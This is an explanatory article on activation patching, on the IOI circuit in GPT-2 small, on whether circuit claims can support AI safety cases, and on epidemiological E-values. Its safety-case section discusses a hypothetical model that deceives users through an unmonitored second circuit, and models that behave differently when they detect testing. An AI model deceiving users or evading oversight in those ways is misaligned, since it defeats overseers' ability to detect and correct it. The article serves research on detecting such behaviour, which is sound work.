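# How fragile are activation patching conclusions to unmodeled pathways?

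## What does activation patching measure?

Activation patching is a method for finding which internal parts of a neural network produce a given behaviour. An experimenter runs the network on one input, replaces part of its internal state with the corresponding state from a run on a different input, and measures how much the output changes. A large change is evidence that the replaced part matters for the behaviour. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the computations of trained networks. Researchers also call it causal tracing, interchange intervention or causal mediation analysis.

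Researchers mostly apply activation patching to language models, to support claims such as "these 26 components are how the model predicts which name comes next". Such a claim can be wrong even if every measurement behind it is right. The behaviour may also run along an unmodeled pathway, meaning a route from input to output that the claim leaves out. The result may hold only for the prompts in the experiment, or the replacement may have pushed the network into a state it would never reach by itself. Epidemiologists, who have a similar worry about hidden causes in their data, use sensitivity analysis to calculate how badly an assumption would have to fail before the conclusion changes. Doing the same for a patching result requires a precise account of what a patch measures, which depends on how the networks are built.

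### The residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Two kinds of component then modify these vectors. Attention heads move information between tokens. For each token, a head weights every earlier token by matching a "query" vector at the receiving token against a "key" vector at the earlier one. It then uses these weights to copy information from the earlier tokens' "value" vectors, which are transformed versions of their vectors. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers work on each token's vector separately. At the end, the model converts the last token's vector into a logit, a raw score, for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more probable it is as the next token.

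GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers, each with an MLP and 12 attention heads, for a total of 144 heads. It is tiny by today's standards, but interpretability researchers have studied its internals more thoroughly than those of perhaps any other language model.

None of these components overwrites the vector it works on. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the running vector as a residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds its result to:

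stream after a layer = stream before it + outputs of its heads + output of its MLP

At any depth, the stream is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier components, so every component has a route around it. If an experimenter replaces the output of one head in layer 9, the later layers still receive the whole stream from before layer 9, plus the outputs of the layer's eleven other heads. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) call this route the bypass in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* and note that the architecture guarantees it.

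The number of routes through a network grows exponentially with the number of layers, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) points out, so nobody tests them all in real models. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, whose output is f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x. The input x appears four times, once for each route: through both layers, through f₁ alone, through f₀ alone, and straight to the output.

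### One patch, step by step

The standard example is indirect object identification (IOI), a grammatical task that Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied in GPT-2 small in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). Each prompt contains two names, one of them twice, and the model should predict the name that occurs once. For example, it should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

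To score the model, they take the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Over 100,000 such prompts GPT-2 small has a mean logit difference of 3.56 and prefers the right name 99.3% of the time. (A logit difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John", since e^3.56 ≈ 35.)

The prompt above is the clean prompt. A patching experiment also needs a corrupted prompt, which matches the clean one but does not call forth the behaviour. Wang and colleagues kept the sentence and put in three unrelated names, so that no name repeats and neither candidate is right. The literature calls these ABC prompts. One patch then takes three runs of the model:

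1. Run the clean prompt, store the output of every head, and note the logit difference.
2. Run the corrupted prompt, store the same things, and note the difference between the same two logits, "Mary" and "John".
3. Run one of the two prompts again. When the computation reaches the chosen head, overwrite its output with the stored output from the other prompt, let everything downstream recompute, and note the logit difference once more.

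The direction of the swap in step 3 determines what the experiment tests. Noising puts a corrupted activation into a clean run to see whether the behaviour breaks. Denoising puts a clean activation into a corrupted run to see whether the behaviour comes back. According to Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, noising tests whether the component is necessary to maintain the behaviour, denoising tests whether it is sufficient to restore it, and neither result implies the other. Vaidyanathan and colleagues describe noising as the current default for ranking components.

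A patch only traces the difference between the two prompts, so the choice of corrupted prompt determines what it can detect. The ABC prompt has no repeated name, so patching from it picks up the components that register repetition. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) makes a smaller change, replacing the second "John" with "Mary" so that "John" becomes the right answer. Both of its prompts contain a repeated name, so a head that registers only that some name repeats would look irrelevant. Patching between any of these prompts will also miss whatever leads the model to predict a name rather than another kind of word, because that is common to all of them.

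The logit difference is also a choice. Heimersheim and Nanda trust it more than other metrics because it ignores components that raise both names equally and is close to a linear function of the residual stream, so a head's contribution counts the same whatever the starting point. By contrast, the same addition to a logit can move a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting point. They also warn of a false positive. If the corrupted run strongly favours the wrong name, a patch that merely damages the model lowers that name's logit and so looks like an improvement.

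### A worked example

Suppose that a model has a logit difference of 4 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Suppose also that two heads, A and B, carry everything that matters in the difference between the prompts, and that they sit in the same layer, so that patching one does not alter the other. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, scale the effect of a denoising patch so that 0 means no better than the corrupted run and 1 means full recovery:

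denoising effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

The matching figure for noising is the share of the behaviour that the patch destroys:

noising effect = (clean − patched) / (clean − corrupted)

We can compare two versions of this model. In the first, the heads' contributions to the logit difference add up, with 3 from A and 1 from B. In the second, the heads overlap, so either one alone brings the logit difference to 3, and both together bring it to 4.

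| | Heads add up | Heads overlap |
|---|---|---|
| A clean, B clean | 4 | 4 |
| A clean, B corrupted | 3 | 3 |
| A corrupted, B clean | 1 | 3 |
| A corrupted, B corrupted | 0 | 0 |
| Denoising effect of A | (3 − 0) / 4 = 0.75 | (3 − 0) / 4 = 0.75 |
| Noising effect of A | (4 − 1) / 4 = 0.75 | (4 − 3) / 4 = 0.25 |

When the heads' effects add up, denoising and noising give the same answer. When they overlap, denoising head A restores three quarters of the behaviour, but noising it removes only one quarter. Both figures are correct, because denoising measures what A adds while B is corrupted, and noising measures what the model loses without A while B is intact. (In causal mediation analysis, the noising figure is a natural indirect effect, the denoising figure is a pure indirect effect, and the gap between them is an interaction.) The gap reverses if the model needs both heads at once, since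 denoising either one alone restores none of the behaviour and noising either one removes all of it.

A denoising score of 1 does not mean that the component does the whole task by itself. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the next position, and a later neuron combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". Denoising the neuron alone restores the answer completely, because its stored activation was computed using the early head's output.

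### What goes in the gap

Replacing a component's activation with one from another prompt is one way to remove what the component contributes. Removing a contribution is called ablation, and types of ablation differ in what the experimenter uses as the replacement.

Zero ablation sets a component's output to zero. It is simple, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value for the model and need not be a neutral state. Later components may rely on a head's average output as a kind of constant, and Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results. They instead used mean ablation, which replaces the component's output with its average over a reference set of prompts. They averaged over the ABC set, separately for each sentence template, to keep the grammar fixed. Resample ablation inserts the component's activation from one other prompt.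 If that prompt is corrupted, this is the same operation as noising.

Mean and resample ablation delete the information that varies across the reference prompts and keep what is constant, which Miller and colleagues describe as an advantage. After a mean ablation over ABC prompts, a head that normally outputs "Mary" still carries the information that it is outputting a name, but not which name. However, Vaidyanathan and colleagues note that the mean is an activation that no input produces, whereas a resampled activation did occur on at least one real prompt.

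### Path patching

An ordinary patch on a head changes what every later component receives. If the logit difference falls, the experimenter cannot tell whether the head acted on the output directly or by way of some other head. Path patching narrows the patch down to particular connections. Wang and colleagues introduced it to measure the effect of a sending head on a chosen receiver, say the query input of a later head. After storing the activations on both prompts, they

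1. run the clean prompt again with the sending head set to its corrupted output and all other heads frozen at their clean outputs, so that the change can only travel through the residual stream and the MLPs;
2. record what the receiver would get in that run;
3. run the clean prompt a last time with the recorded value at the receiver and nothing else changed, and read off the logit difference.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues generalised the procedure to test hypotheses about which paths matter. A hypothesis is a set of paths claimed to matter, and the test feeds another input into all the remaining paths at once. If the hypothesis is right, the output does not change. They tried this on induction heads, which continue a repeated pattern (having seen "A B" earlier, they raise the logit of "B" after the next "A"). In a two-layer model, the paths in the minimal textbook account explained 28.2%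 of the effect, on a scale where 0% is no better than treating the induction heads as irrelevant and 100% means the same loss as the original model on every example. A revised hypothesis, which mainly added paths through first-layer heads that attend to their own position, reached 48.6%. Patching the remaining paths thus showed that the minimal account had left out quite a lot.

### Circuits, faithfulness and the IOI circuit

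A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections said to produce a given behaviour. A task may have more than one circuit, although researchers speak of "the" circuit for a task. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for one copying task from five models and found that circuits with different connections carried out the same computation.

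The usual test of a circuit is faithfulness: how much of the full model's behaviour survives when everything outside the circuit is ablated. Wang and colleagues report it as a gap, the full model's mean logit difference minus the circuit's, where zero is perfect. Others report a ratio. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, use

faithfulness = (circuit − nothing) / (full model − nothing)

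where "nothing" is the score with every component ablated. In the worked example, a circuit consisting of head A alone has a gap of 1 and a ratio of 0.75, and it gets those same scores whether the heads add up or overlap.

Researchers can also measure faithfulness by denoising, which places the circuit's clean activations in a corrupted run. Miller and colleagues point out that this is a weaker test of the circuit's boundaries, because clean information can flow out of the circuit and through connections the circuit does not include. Corrupting everything outside the circuit confines the clean signal to the circuit.

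Wang and colleagues found the 26 attention heads in the IOI circuit by path patching backwards from the logits. They first looked for heads that affect the logits directly, then for heads that affect those heads, and so on. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, counting from zero.

| Group | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Pass information about each token to the token after it |
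| Duplicate token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Signal the same repetition, using the previous token heads' output |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Steer the name movers' attention away from the repeated name (S stands for subject) |
| Name mover heads | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
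| Negative name mover heads | 10.7, 11.10 | Do the reverse, and lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Move the name when the name movers are knocked out |

The first five groups, read from top to bottom, give an algorithm that a person could follow: find the names, discard the one that repeats, and output the other. The negative name movers work against the last step. The evidence for the individual roles includes more than patching. Wang and colleagues also simulated what each name mover head would output if it attended fully to a given name. In over 95% of cases, that name's logit was among the five highest, compared with under 20% for an average head.

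With mean ablation of all the heads outside it, the circuit's logit difference is 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, so it keeps 87%. That figure covers only attention heads, because the MLPs ran as normal. When Wang and colleagues knocked out every MLP after the first, the logit difference dropped to −1.1, which means the model favoured the wrong name. They left the MLPs' role to future work. Tigges and colleagues later found much the same algorithm in Pythia, a family of open models which they studied at sizes from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, so the broad outline is not specific to GPT-2 small.

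### From one patch to a mechanism

A single patch measures exactly how much overwriting one component's output with a given replacement changes the logit difference on a given prompt. Anyone with the model's weights can repeat the experiment and get the same number, up to rounding. Medical researchers can't measure a drug's effect on a patient this directly, because they can't give the same patient both the drug and the placebo at the same moment. Averaging over many prompts adds only ordinary sampling error.

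But we need three more assumptions to conclude from the patch that this component, or this circuit, is the mechanism the model uses to perform the task.

Activation patching scores don't rule out other pathways that matter. In the worked example with overlapping heads, noising A gives an effect of 0.25, and so does noising B. An experimenter who reads these scores as shares of the behaviour would conclude that half of it comes from somewhere else, when A and B together account for all of it. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and overlook a pathway, since a circuit containing only A passes with 75% faithfulness, and that score doesn't reveal that B can do the same job.

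The model must also behave the same way on other prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda state bluntly that a patching result is evidence only about the model's behaviour on the prompts it came from. Wang and colleagues gave an example by inserting a harmless sentence such as "Mary had a good day" into the IOI prompt, so that both names occur twice. The logit difference fell to 1.23, and GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name 23% of the time. An extra mention of John, added as a control, did not hurt performance. This partly supports the circuit, because they based the attack on its reliance on detecting repetition. But the S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", a pattern that cannot arise on the original prompts, and Wang and colleagues say that their analysis does not cover it.

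The remaining assumption is that the patched state is natural, or at least that later layers respond to it as they would to a natural one. Interpretability researchers call an internal state off-manifold if it is unlike any that the model reaches on natural inputs. Zhang and Nanda found signs that this assumption may fail when prompts are corrupted by adding random noise to the token vectors, another common technique. Head 0.10, a duplicate token head that helps on clean prompts, appeared to hurt performance. It did not appear harmful when they swapped in real names instead, and its usual attention to the repeated name had largely vanished under the noise. They call this evidence tentative.

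Using activations from real prompts reduces the problem but does not remove it. A patched run combines one head's output from the corrupted prompt with everything else from the clean one. Each part occurred on a real prompt, but there may be no prompt that produces them together. We cannot tell from the logit difference alone whether the later layers processed this combination in their usual way.

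## Which circuit claims could a safety case rest on?

An error in the published account of how GPT-2 small picks a name harms nobody, but a false circuit claim could cause harm if a developer relied partly on it to release a powerful model. The developer would make the claim in a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers have long written safety cases in industries such as nuclear power and rail.

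A safety case starts from a top-level claim, for example that a model will not cause a catastrophe when a company's own programmers use it. The argument breaks this claim into narrower ones until evidence can support each directly. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) explains that engineers often draw the result as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation and maintain it throughout the system's development and use. A reader can then trace which conclusions depend on any piece of evidence.

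*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts safety arguments for AI systems into four categories. A developer can argue that a model cannot cause a catastrophe, that control measures would stop it, that it is trustworthy even though it could do harm, or that credible AI advisors vouch for it. Interpretability bears mainly on trustworthiness, because two models can behave alike in every test for different reasons. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) suggests that developers could use interpretability either to detect misalignment (goals that conflict with the developer's) or to remove it. For detection, they would need a red team or other evidence to show that the detector is accurate.

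### Sketches and real reports

*Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* (Grosse, 2024) describes what a safety case based on interpretability might look like. In Anthropic's safety policy, ASL-4 is a level for systems that could, for instance, carry out AI research by themselves. The sketch relies on sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few "features" from a long learned list. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept. The developer would look for features of high concern, such as the intent to carry out a harmful plan, and monitor them. If these features activated more than a handful of times in deployment, the developer would withdraw the model and go back to a weaker one.

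Steering experiments and red-blue games also support the monitoring. In steering experiments, researchers strengthen or weaken a feature while the model runs to see whether the model behaves differently when it represents its situation as a test. In red-blue games, one team deliberately trains misaligned models and another tries to expose them with the interpretability tools.

The weak point is finding the features. *Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill's Shortform* points out that dictionary learning, which includes sparse autoencoders, generally learns only features that occur on some of its inputs, and a feature of high concern should almost never occur on ordinary inputs. A reply on behalf of the team behind the sketch agreed that this is an open problem and added that a version based on circuits would follow similar logic. Grosse calls the sketches hypothetical and thinks that none of them "fully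 succeeds in addressing the sabotage risk".

Anthropic's actual reports rely on interpretability far less. In October 2025 the company published a pilot risk report on Claude Opus 4. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) presents it as the first safety case of its kind from a frontier developer. The announcement, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), calls it a "risk report" instead because it describes the level of risk and does not argue that this level meets a target. The case combines capability tests, behavioural audits and monitoring. Anthropic (2025) states in the report that it did not use interpretability tools "in any significant way".

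Interpretability has a supporting role in Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 (2026). Anthropic used steering to suppress features that might make the model believe it was being tested, and ran most of its important evaluations with and without this steering. Interpretability researchers also spent several person-weeks on open-ended investigation. Anthropic thinks it likely, though not certain, that this work would have caught misaligned goals active across many contexts, but does not think it would have caught misalignment that appears only in contexts the researchers did not study.

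Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) went further. According to the notes in *White-Box Interpretability*, Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on a middle layer and used gradient attributions to find causally important features. A gradient attribution uses the slope of the output to estimate the effect of a small change to a feature, without making the change. *Section 4b* of the same notes describes an automated pipeline that then used features for concepts such as deception to monitor transcripts from training.

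So steering provides some of the evidence, and gradient attributions, which approximate ablation, help select features. But this evidence supports claims about features, not circuits, and nobody appears to have based a deployed model's safety case on a circuit yet. How much a circuit could contribute to a safety case depends on what the developer claims about it.

### Four claims about a circuit

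| Claim | Evidence from patching | What would overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| A component matters | Patching it changes the logit difference | The effect disappears with a more natural replacement, or comes from general damage to the model |
| A circuit accounts for at least a stated share of a behaviour | Faithfulness is above that share | Faithfulness falls below the share with prompts, a metric or an ablation that fit the claim equally well |
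| A circuit suffices | The behaviour survives when everything outside the circuit is ablated | The circuit fails on a prompt that the claim covers, or depended on something left running outside it |
| No other mechanism produces the behaviour | The behaviour disappears when the circuit is ablated | One other route, on any input the claim covers |

In the IOI circuit, the claim that the name mover heads matter is easy to defend, because patching their direct path to the output changes the logit difference and researchers can check the result with several kinds of replacement. (A small effect would not show that a head matters little, as the worked example with overlapping heads illustrates.) The claim that the circuit's 26 heads account for at least 80% of the logit difference also holds, at 87%, but the margin is narrower. The circuit's logit difference is about 3.10 and the threshold is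 2.85, so a drop of more than about 0.25 would make the claim false.

The claim that the 26 heads suffice is false as stated, because they reach 87% only with every MLP running, and the model fails without the later MLPs. Anyone who had claimed beforehand that only the usual name movers could do this job would also have been wrong, because the eight backup heads can do it too.

Suppose a developer finds a circuit by which a model deceives its users. Evidence that the circuit's components contribute to the deception may be enough to show that the model is dangerous and stop a release. To go ahead with the release, the developer might ablate the circuit, or leave it in place and raise an alarm whenever it becomes active. Either plan relies on inferring that the model is honest when the circuit is ablated or inactive, and this inference fails if the model can deceive by another route. Proving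 that the circuit suffices for deception wouldn't justify the inference, because a second circuit might also suffice.

The claims in real safety cases tend to take this negative form. One of the main claims in Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* is that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely". Finding a circuit for honest behaviour would not establish that. Anthropic's use of steering has the same limitation. If the model still behaves well after researchers suppress one representation of "this is a test", that is reassuring only if no other representation carries the same information. Anthropic therefore combines steering with other measures, such as building test scenarios from real internal use.

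Patching gives little support to negative claims, such as that no other mechanism performs the task, because each patch tests one intervention on one set of prompts. GPT-2 small has 118 heads outside the IOI circuit, and any of their 2^118 (about 3 × 10^35) subsets might be another mechanism. Ablating the whole circuit is a useful shortcut because it tests what all 118 heads can do together. But some of these heads may cancel others out, and an alternative mechanism may share a few heads with the circuit and be disabled with it, or may be active only on untested prompts.

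Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, describe the same gap using Judea Pearl's ladder of association, intervention and counterfactuals, where evidence from one rung does not justify claims on the next. Their example is a model that refuses harmful requests. If a layer's activations predict refusal, researchers can conclude that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer computes it. If changing the activations changes refusal, they can conclude that this intervention works under the tested conditions, but not that they have found *the* refusal mechanism or that the result will hold against new jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards).

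Claims on the top rung are about what activation would have made the model refuse one particular prompt on which it complied. Joshi and colleagues consider such claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. That seems too pessimistic for a fully specified patch, because anyone with the weights can rerun the prompt with the patch and check whether the model refuses. Their view is more convincing for a change to a concept such as harmfulness, since nobody knows exactly which activations represent it.

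An "equivalence class" is the set of all hypotheses that a given set of experiments cannot tell apart. For example, a model with a single route to a behaviour and a model with a second, dormant route can give identical patching results until a prompt or an intervention activates the second route. A circuit claim based on patching is therefore at best a claim about the whole class.

### One source of evidence among several

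Some people hope better tools will close this gap. *The Urgency of Interpretability* (Amodei, 2025) compares the goal to a highly precise MRI scan that would fully reveal a model's inner workings. The argument for relying on such a scan is that a deceptive model can produce the answers its testers want, but its internal processes would be much harder to fake.

In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, rejects this argument, which he used to accept. He thinks it holds behavioural tests to a standard that interpretability cannot meet either. He defines high reliability as something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, and he doubts that any current method will achieve it with superintelligent systems. One of his reasons is that researchers who find no deception circuit may have missed one, and nobody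 knows whether they would need to understand 90% of the model or 99.99% to rule one out.

A commenter on the post suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out the rest, including any deception circuit in it. They would then need to show only that the known circuit suffices, which is much easier to test than the claim that no other mechanism exists. But another commenter replied that existing explanations recover perhaps 20–50% of the small parts of models they address. The reconstruction might also carry over behaviour that nobody understands, for instance in the exact values of its activations. The idea is sound in principle, but current explanations are far from good enough to support it.

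Nanda concludes that interpretability should be one of several imperfect safeguards, where it can add a signal whose errors differ from those of other methods. His team has since moved away from complete reverse-engineering. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) cites Anthropic's work on test awareness in a Claude Sonnet model, where simple steering worked better than more complex methods.

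The portfolio argument is persuasive, but how much interpretability adds depends on how much its errors differ from those of the other methods. A behavioural test and a patching experiment on the same prompts will both miss a mechanism that those prompts don't activate. The Opus 4.6 report has this gap even when its behavioural and interpretability evidence are combined. Anthropic says that it cannot fully rule out misalignment in scenarios beyond those it tested, and its interpretability work was unlikely to catch misalignment outside the contexts it covered.

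### Stating the assumptions

A reader of a safety case can discount a circuit claim properly only if its authors state what it assumes. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, find that interpretability researchers rarely do. Economists who claim that one thing causes another normally state their identification assumptions, the conditions under which the causal conclusion follows from the data. For activation patching, Lin and Liu list three:

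- Circuit completeness: the targeted components account for all causal pathways.
- Pathway exclusivity: patching does not activate dormant parallel circuits.
- Metric sufficiency: the behavioural metric reflects the property of interest.

Circuit completeness means that no mechanism outside the circuit produces the behaviour. A safety case that needs to establish this can't also assume it. Despite its name, pathway exclusivity covers only the pathways that the patch itself might activate. Even the claim that a component matters depends on it, because a patch may change the output through a pathway that is inactive in normal use.

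Lin and Liu first audited ten papers chosen to cover circuits, sparse autoencoders, probing and causal abstraction (matching a network's internals to a simpler causal model). One coder read each paper. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed some of them. Five treated a validation metric such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without stating the assumptions that would justify this, and three more did so in part. The other two, both critiques of existing methods, clearly separated validation from identification.

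Two coders then independently rated 30 papers and found no section on identification assumptions in any of them. Between 19 and 26 of the papers were rated as treating a validation metric as causal support, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements. But the coders worked from titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue. An abstract would not normally reveal whether the main text has a section on identification assumptions, so the 0 out of 30 is weaker evidence than the 0 out of 10.

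The coders also often disagreed. They gave the same rating on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions 57% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.26 (0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement). Kappa was 0.43 on whether a paper substituted a metric for an assumption. Lin and Liu accept that the exact counts are unreliable, and argue that the disagreement shows how unclearly papers state their assumptions. It could equally show that the coding rules were unclear. The audit makes a good case that papers commonly substitute metrics for assumptions, but does not establish how commonly. Under the stricter count, 2 of the 7 papers on activation patching did so, compared with all 6 on sparse autoencoders. Lin and Liu attribute the better result for patching to earlier research on how it can mislead.

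They propose that a paper making causal claims should do five things:

1. State in the abstract whether the claim is causal or only an association.
2. If it is causal, name the identification strategy behind it.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, give a test that could falsify it, a sensitivity analysis, or a finding that would count against it.
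5. Discuss how the conclusions change if key assumptions fail.

For the IOI paper, this would mean stating all three patching assumptions and testing the first two. Lin and Liu say that Wang and colleagues never addressed the possibility of parallel pathways. That is a little unfair given the eight backup heads, but the paper never explicitly states that the circuit includes every pathway for the task.

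Lin and Liu also answer three objections. The first is that interpretability is engineering, not causal science. They reply that authors who avoid causal language need not follow the protocol. The second is that formal disclosure is premature. They reply that they ask authors only to state assumptions the experiments already require, and do not impose any particular causal framework. The third is that authors might fill the new section with boilerplate. They concede this, and want reviewers to distinguish it from real tests. Boilerplate would be a worse problem in a safety case, where the developer has a commercial interest in a favourable verdict.

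The protocol could also require authors to work out how large a violation of an assumption would overturn their conclusion. They can currently satisfy the fourth point just by naming a finding that would count against the assumption. A second pathway violates circuit completeness whether it carries 1% or 60% of a behaviour. But if the pathways' contributions are additive, only the 60% pathway would overturn a claim that the circuit accounts for at least 80% of the behaviour.

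## How do epidemiologists measure how strong a hidden cause would have to be?

Since 1959, epidemiologists have been calculating how strong a hidden cause would have to be to overturn a conclusion, starting with the conclusion that smoking causes lung cancer. Several studies had found that smokers got the disease far more often than non-smokers, but nobody had run a randomised experiment. In 1958, Ronald Fisher, a founder of modern statistics and a smoker, suggested that the same genes might incline people to smoke and make them prone to cancer. *Simpson's Paradox and Cornfield's Conditions* (Schield, 1999) reports that Fisher found distinct differences in smoking habits in 51% of fraternal twin pairs but only 24% of identical pairs, which suggested that genes influence smoking.

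Fisher was describing confounding. A confounder is a third factor related to both the exposure (here smoking) and the outcome (lung cancer), so the two can occur together even if neither affects the other. Researchers routinely adjust for confounders, but they can only adjust for those they have measured.

Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues replied in *Smoking and lung cancer* (1959, reprinted in 2009) by working out how strong such a factor would have to be. They used the risk ratio, which is the risk of the outcome among exposed people divided by the risk among unexposed people. For smoking and lung cancer it was about 9. Suppose smoking is harmless and the whole difference comes from a hidden factor X. If nobody without X ever got lung cancer, each group's risk would be proportional to the share of the group that has X, so X would have to be nine times as common among smokers as among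 non-smokers. If people without X sometimes get the disease too, the same difference in X produces a smaller risk ratio, so X would have to be more than nine times as common among smokers. In either case, at most one non-smoker in nine could have X, even if every smoker had it.

The hidden factor must also have a large effect on the disease. According to *Generalized Cornfield conditions for the risk difference* (Ding and VanderWeele, 2014), the classical condition requires that the confounder's association with the exposure and its association with the outcome each exceed the observed risk ratio.

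Schield compares the required factor of nine with the roughly two-to-one ratio in Fisher's twin data, but concedes that the two ratios measure different things. He also quotes the statistician Paul Rosenbaum, who called the argument "an important conceptual advance". The objection that a hidden bias might explain the result applies to any observational study, but after 1959 a critic of a particular study had to propose a bias of a particular size.

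This did not settle the dispute by itself. Zwahlen (2009), in *Cornfield on cigarette smoking and lung cancer and how to assess causality*, notes that Cornfield and colleagues could not refute every objection. They argued that nobody had suggested a strong enough factor, and also cited animal experiments and a risk ratio of about 60 for heavy smokers. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* attributes the rejection of Fisher's hypothesis mostly to time trends. Lung cancer had become much more common within a few decades, and a population's genes don't change that fast.

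### The bounding factor

Cornfield's condition looks at each of the hidden cause's two links separately. Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, combine them. For a hidden cause that people either have or lack, let

- RR1 be how many times as common it is among exposed people as among unexposed people;
- RR2 be how many times it multiplies the risk of the outcome, among people with the same exposure.

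The most that such a confounder can inflate the observed risk ratio is the bounding factor

B = RR1·RR2 / (RR1 + RR2 − 1)

so the true risk ratio is at least the observed one divided by B. The formula is easy to derive if the exposure has no effect of its own:

1. Let r be the risk for people without the hidden cause, so that people with it have a risk of RR2·r. If a share p of exposed people have it, then so do a share p/RR1 of unexposed people.
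2. The average risk is r(1 + (RR2 − 1)p) among exposed people and r(1 + (RR2 − 1)p/RR1) among unexposed people.
3. The observed risk ratio is the first of these expressions divided by the second. It grows with p, so it is largest when p = 1 and every exposed person has the hidden cause.
4. Setting p = 1 gives RR2 / (1 + (RR2 − 1)/RR1), which simplifies to B.

If the exposure multiplies everyone's risk by the same factor, that factor multiplies the observed ratio but does not change B. Ding and VanderWeele prove that the bound also holds when the exposure and the hidden cause interact, and when there are several hidden causes with any number of levels. RR1 and RR2 are then the largest ratios across those levels. "Without assumptions" in their title applies to statements about how strong confounding would have to be. They point out that saying how strong it actually is requires an assumption.

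The bounding factor B is always smaller than both RR1 and RR2 when these exceed 1. Cornfield's condition is the special case in which one of these ratios is infinite. The smoking result is therefore considerably stronger than Cornfield and colleagues knew. In one large study the risk ratio was 10.73, and a confounder with both ratios at 10.73 would just have met Cornfield's condition. But B for that confounder is only 5.63, which leaves a true risk ratio of at least 10.73 / 5.63 = 1.91.

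### The E-value

The bounding factor requires two numbers that nobody knows. VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, reduce them to one by asking how large both would have to be if they were equal. They call the answer the E-value. Setting RR1 = RR2 = E and B equal to the observed risk ratio RR gives E² / (2E − 1) = RR, a quadratic equation whose relevant solution is

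E = RR + √(RR(RR − 1))

For RR = 2, this is 2 + √2 ≈ 3.41. A hidden cause that was 3.41 times as common among exposed people, and multiplied the risk by 3.41, could produce an observed risk ratio of 2 even if the exposure had no effect. The two factors can also differ. If the hidden cause is 3 times as common among exposed people, it must multiply the risk by 4, and if it is 2.5 times as common, it must multiply the risk by 6.

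VanderWeele and Ding recommend a second E-value for the end of the 95% confidence interval closer to "no effect", because sampling error may already account for part of the result. For a protective exposure, they first invert the risk ratio. The table lists their breastfeeding examples and the smoking study.

| Exposure and outcome | Risk ratio (95% interval) | E-value | E-value for the interval |
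|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking, lung cancer | 10.73 (8.02–14.36) | 20.95 | 15.52 |
| Formula feeding only, infant death from respiratory infection | 3.9 (1.8–8.7) | 7.2 | 3.0 |
| Breastfeeding for 6–12 months, mother's ovarian cancer | 0.5 (0.3–0.8) | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| Breastfeeding, childhood leukaemia | 0.80 (0.71–0.91) | 1.8 | 1.4 |

The leukaemia result has a smaller p-value than the ovarian cancer result (below 0.001, against 0.006), so chance is a less likely explanation for it. But a much weaker confounder could explain it away. A larger sample makes a p-value smaller but doesn't reduce confounding.

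Epidemiologists can also calculate an E-value for thresholds other than "no effect". To bring an observed risk ratio RR down to a value T, both ratios must reach (RR + √(RR(RR − T))) / T. They must reach 4.44 to reduce a risk ratio of 2.5 to 1, but only 2.72 to reduce it to 1.5. A claim that an effect has at least a stated size is therefore easier to overturn than a claim that there is any effect.

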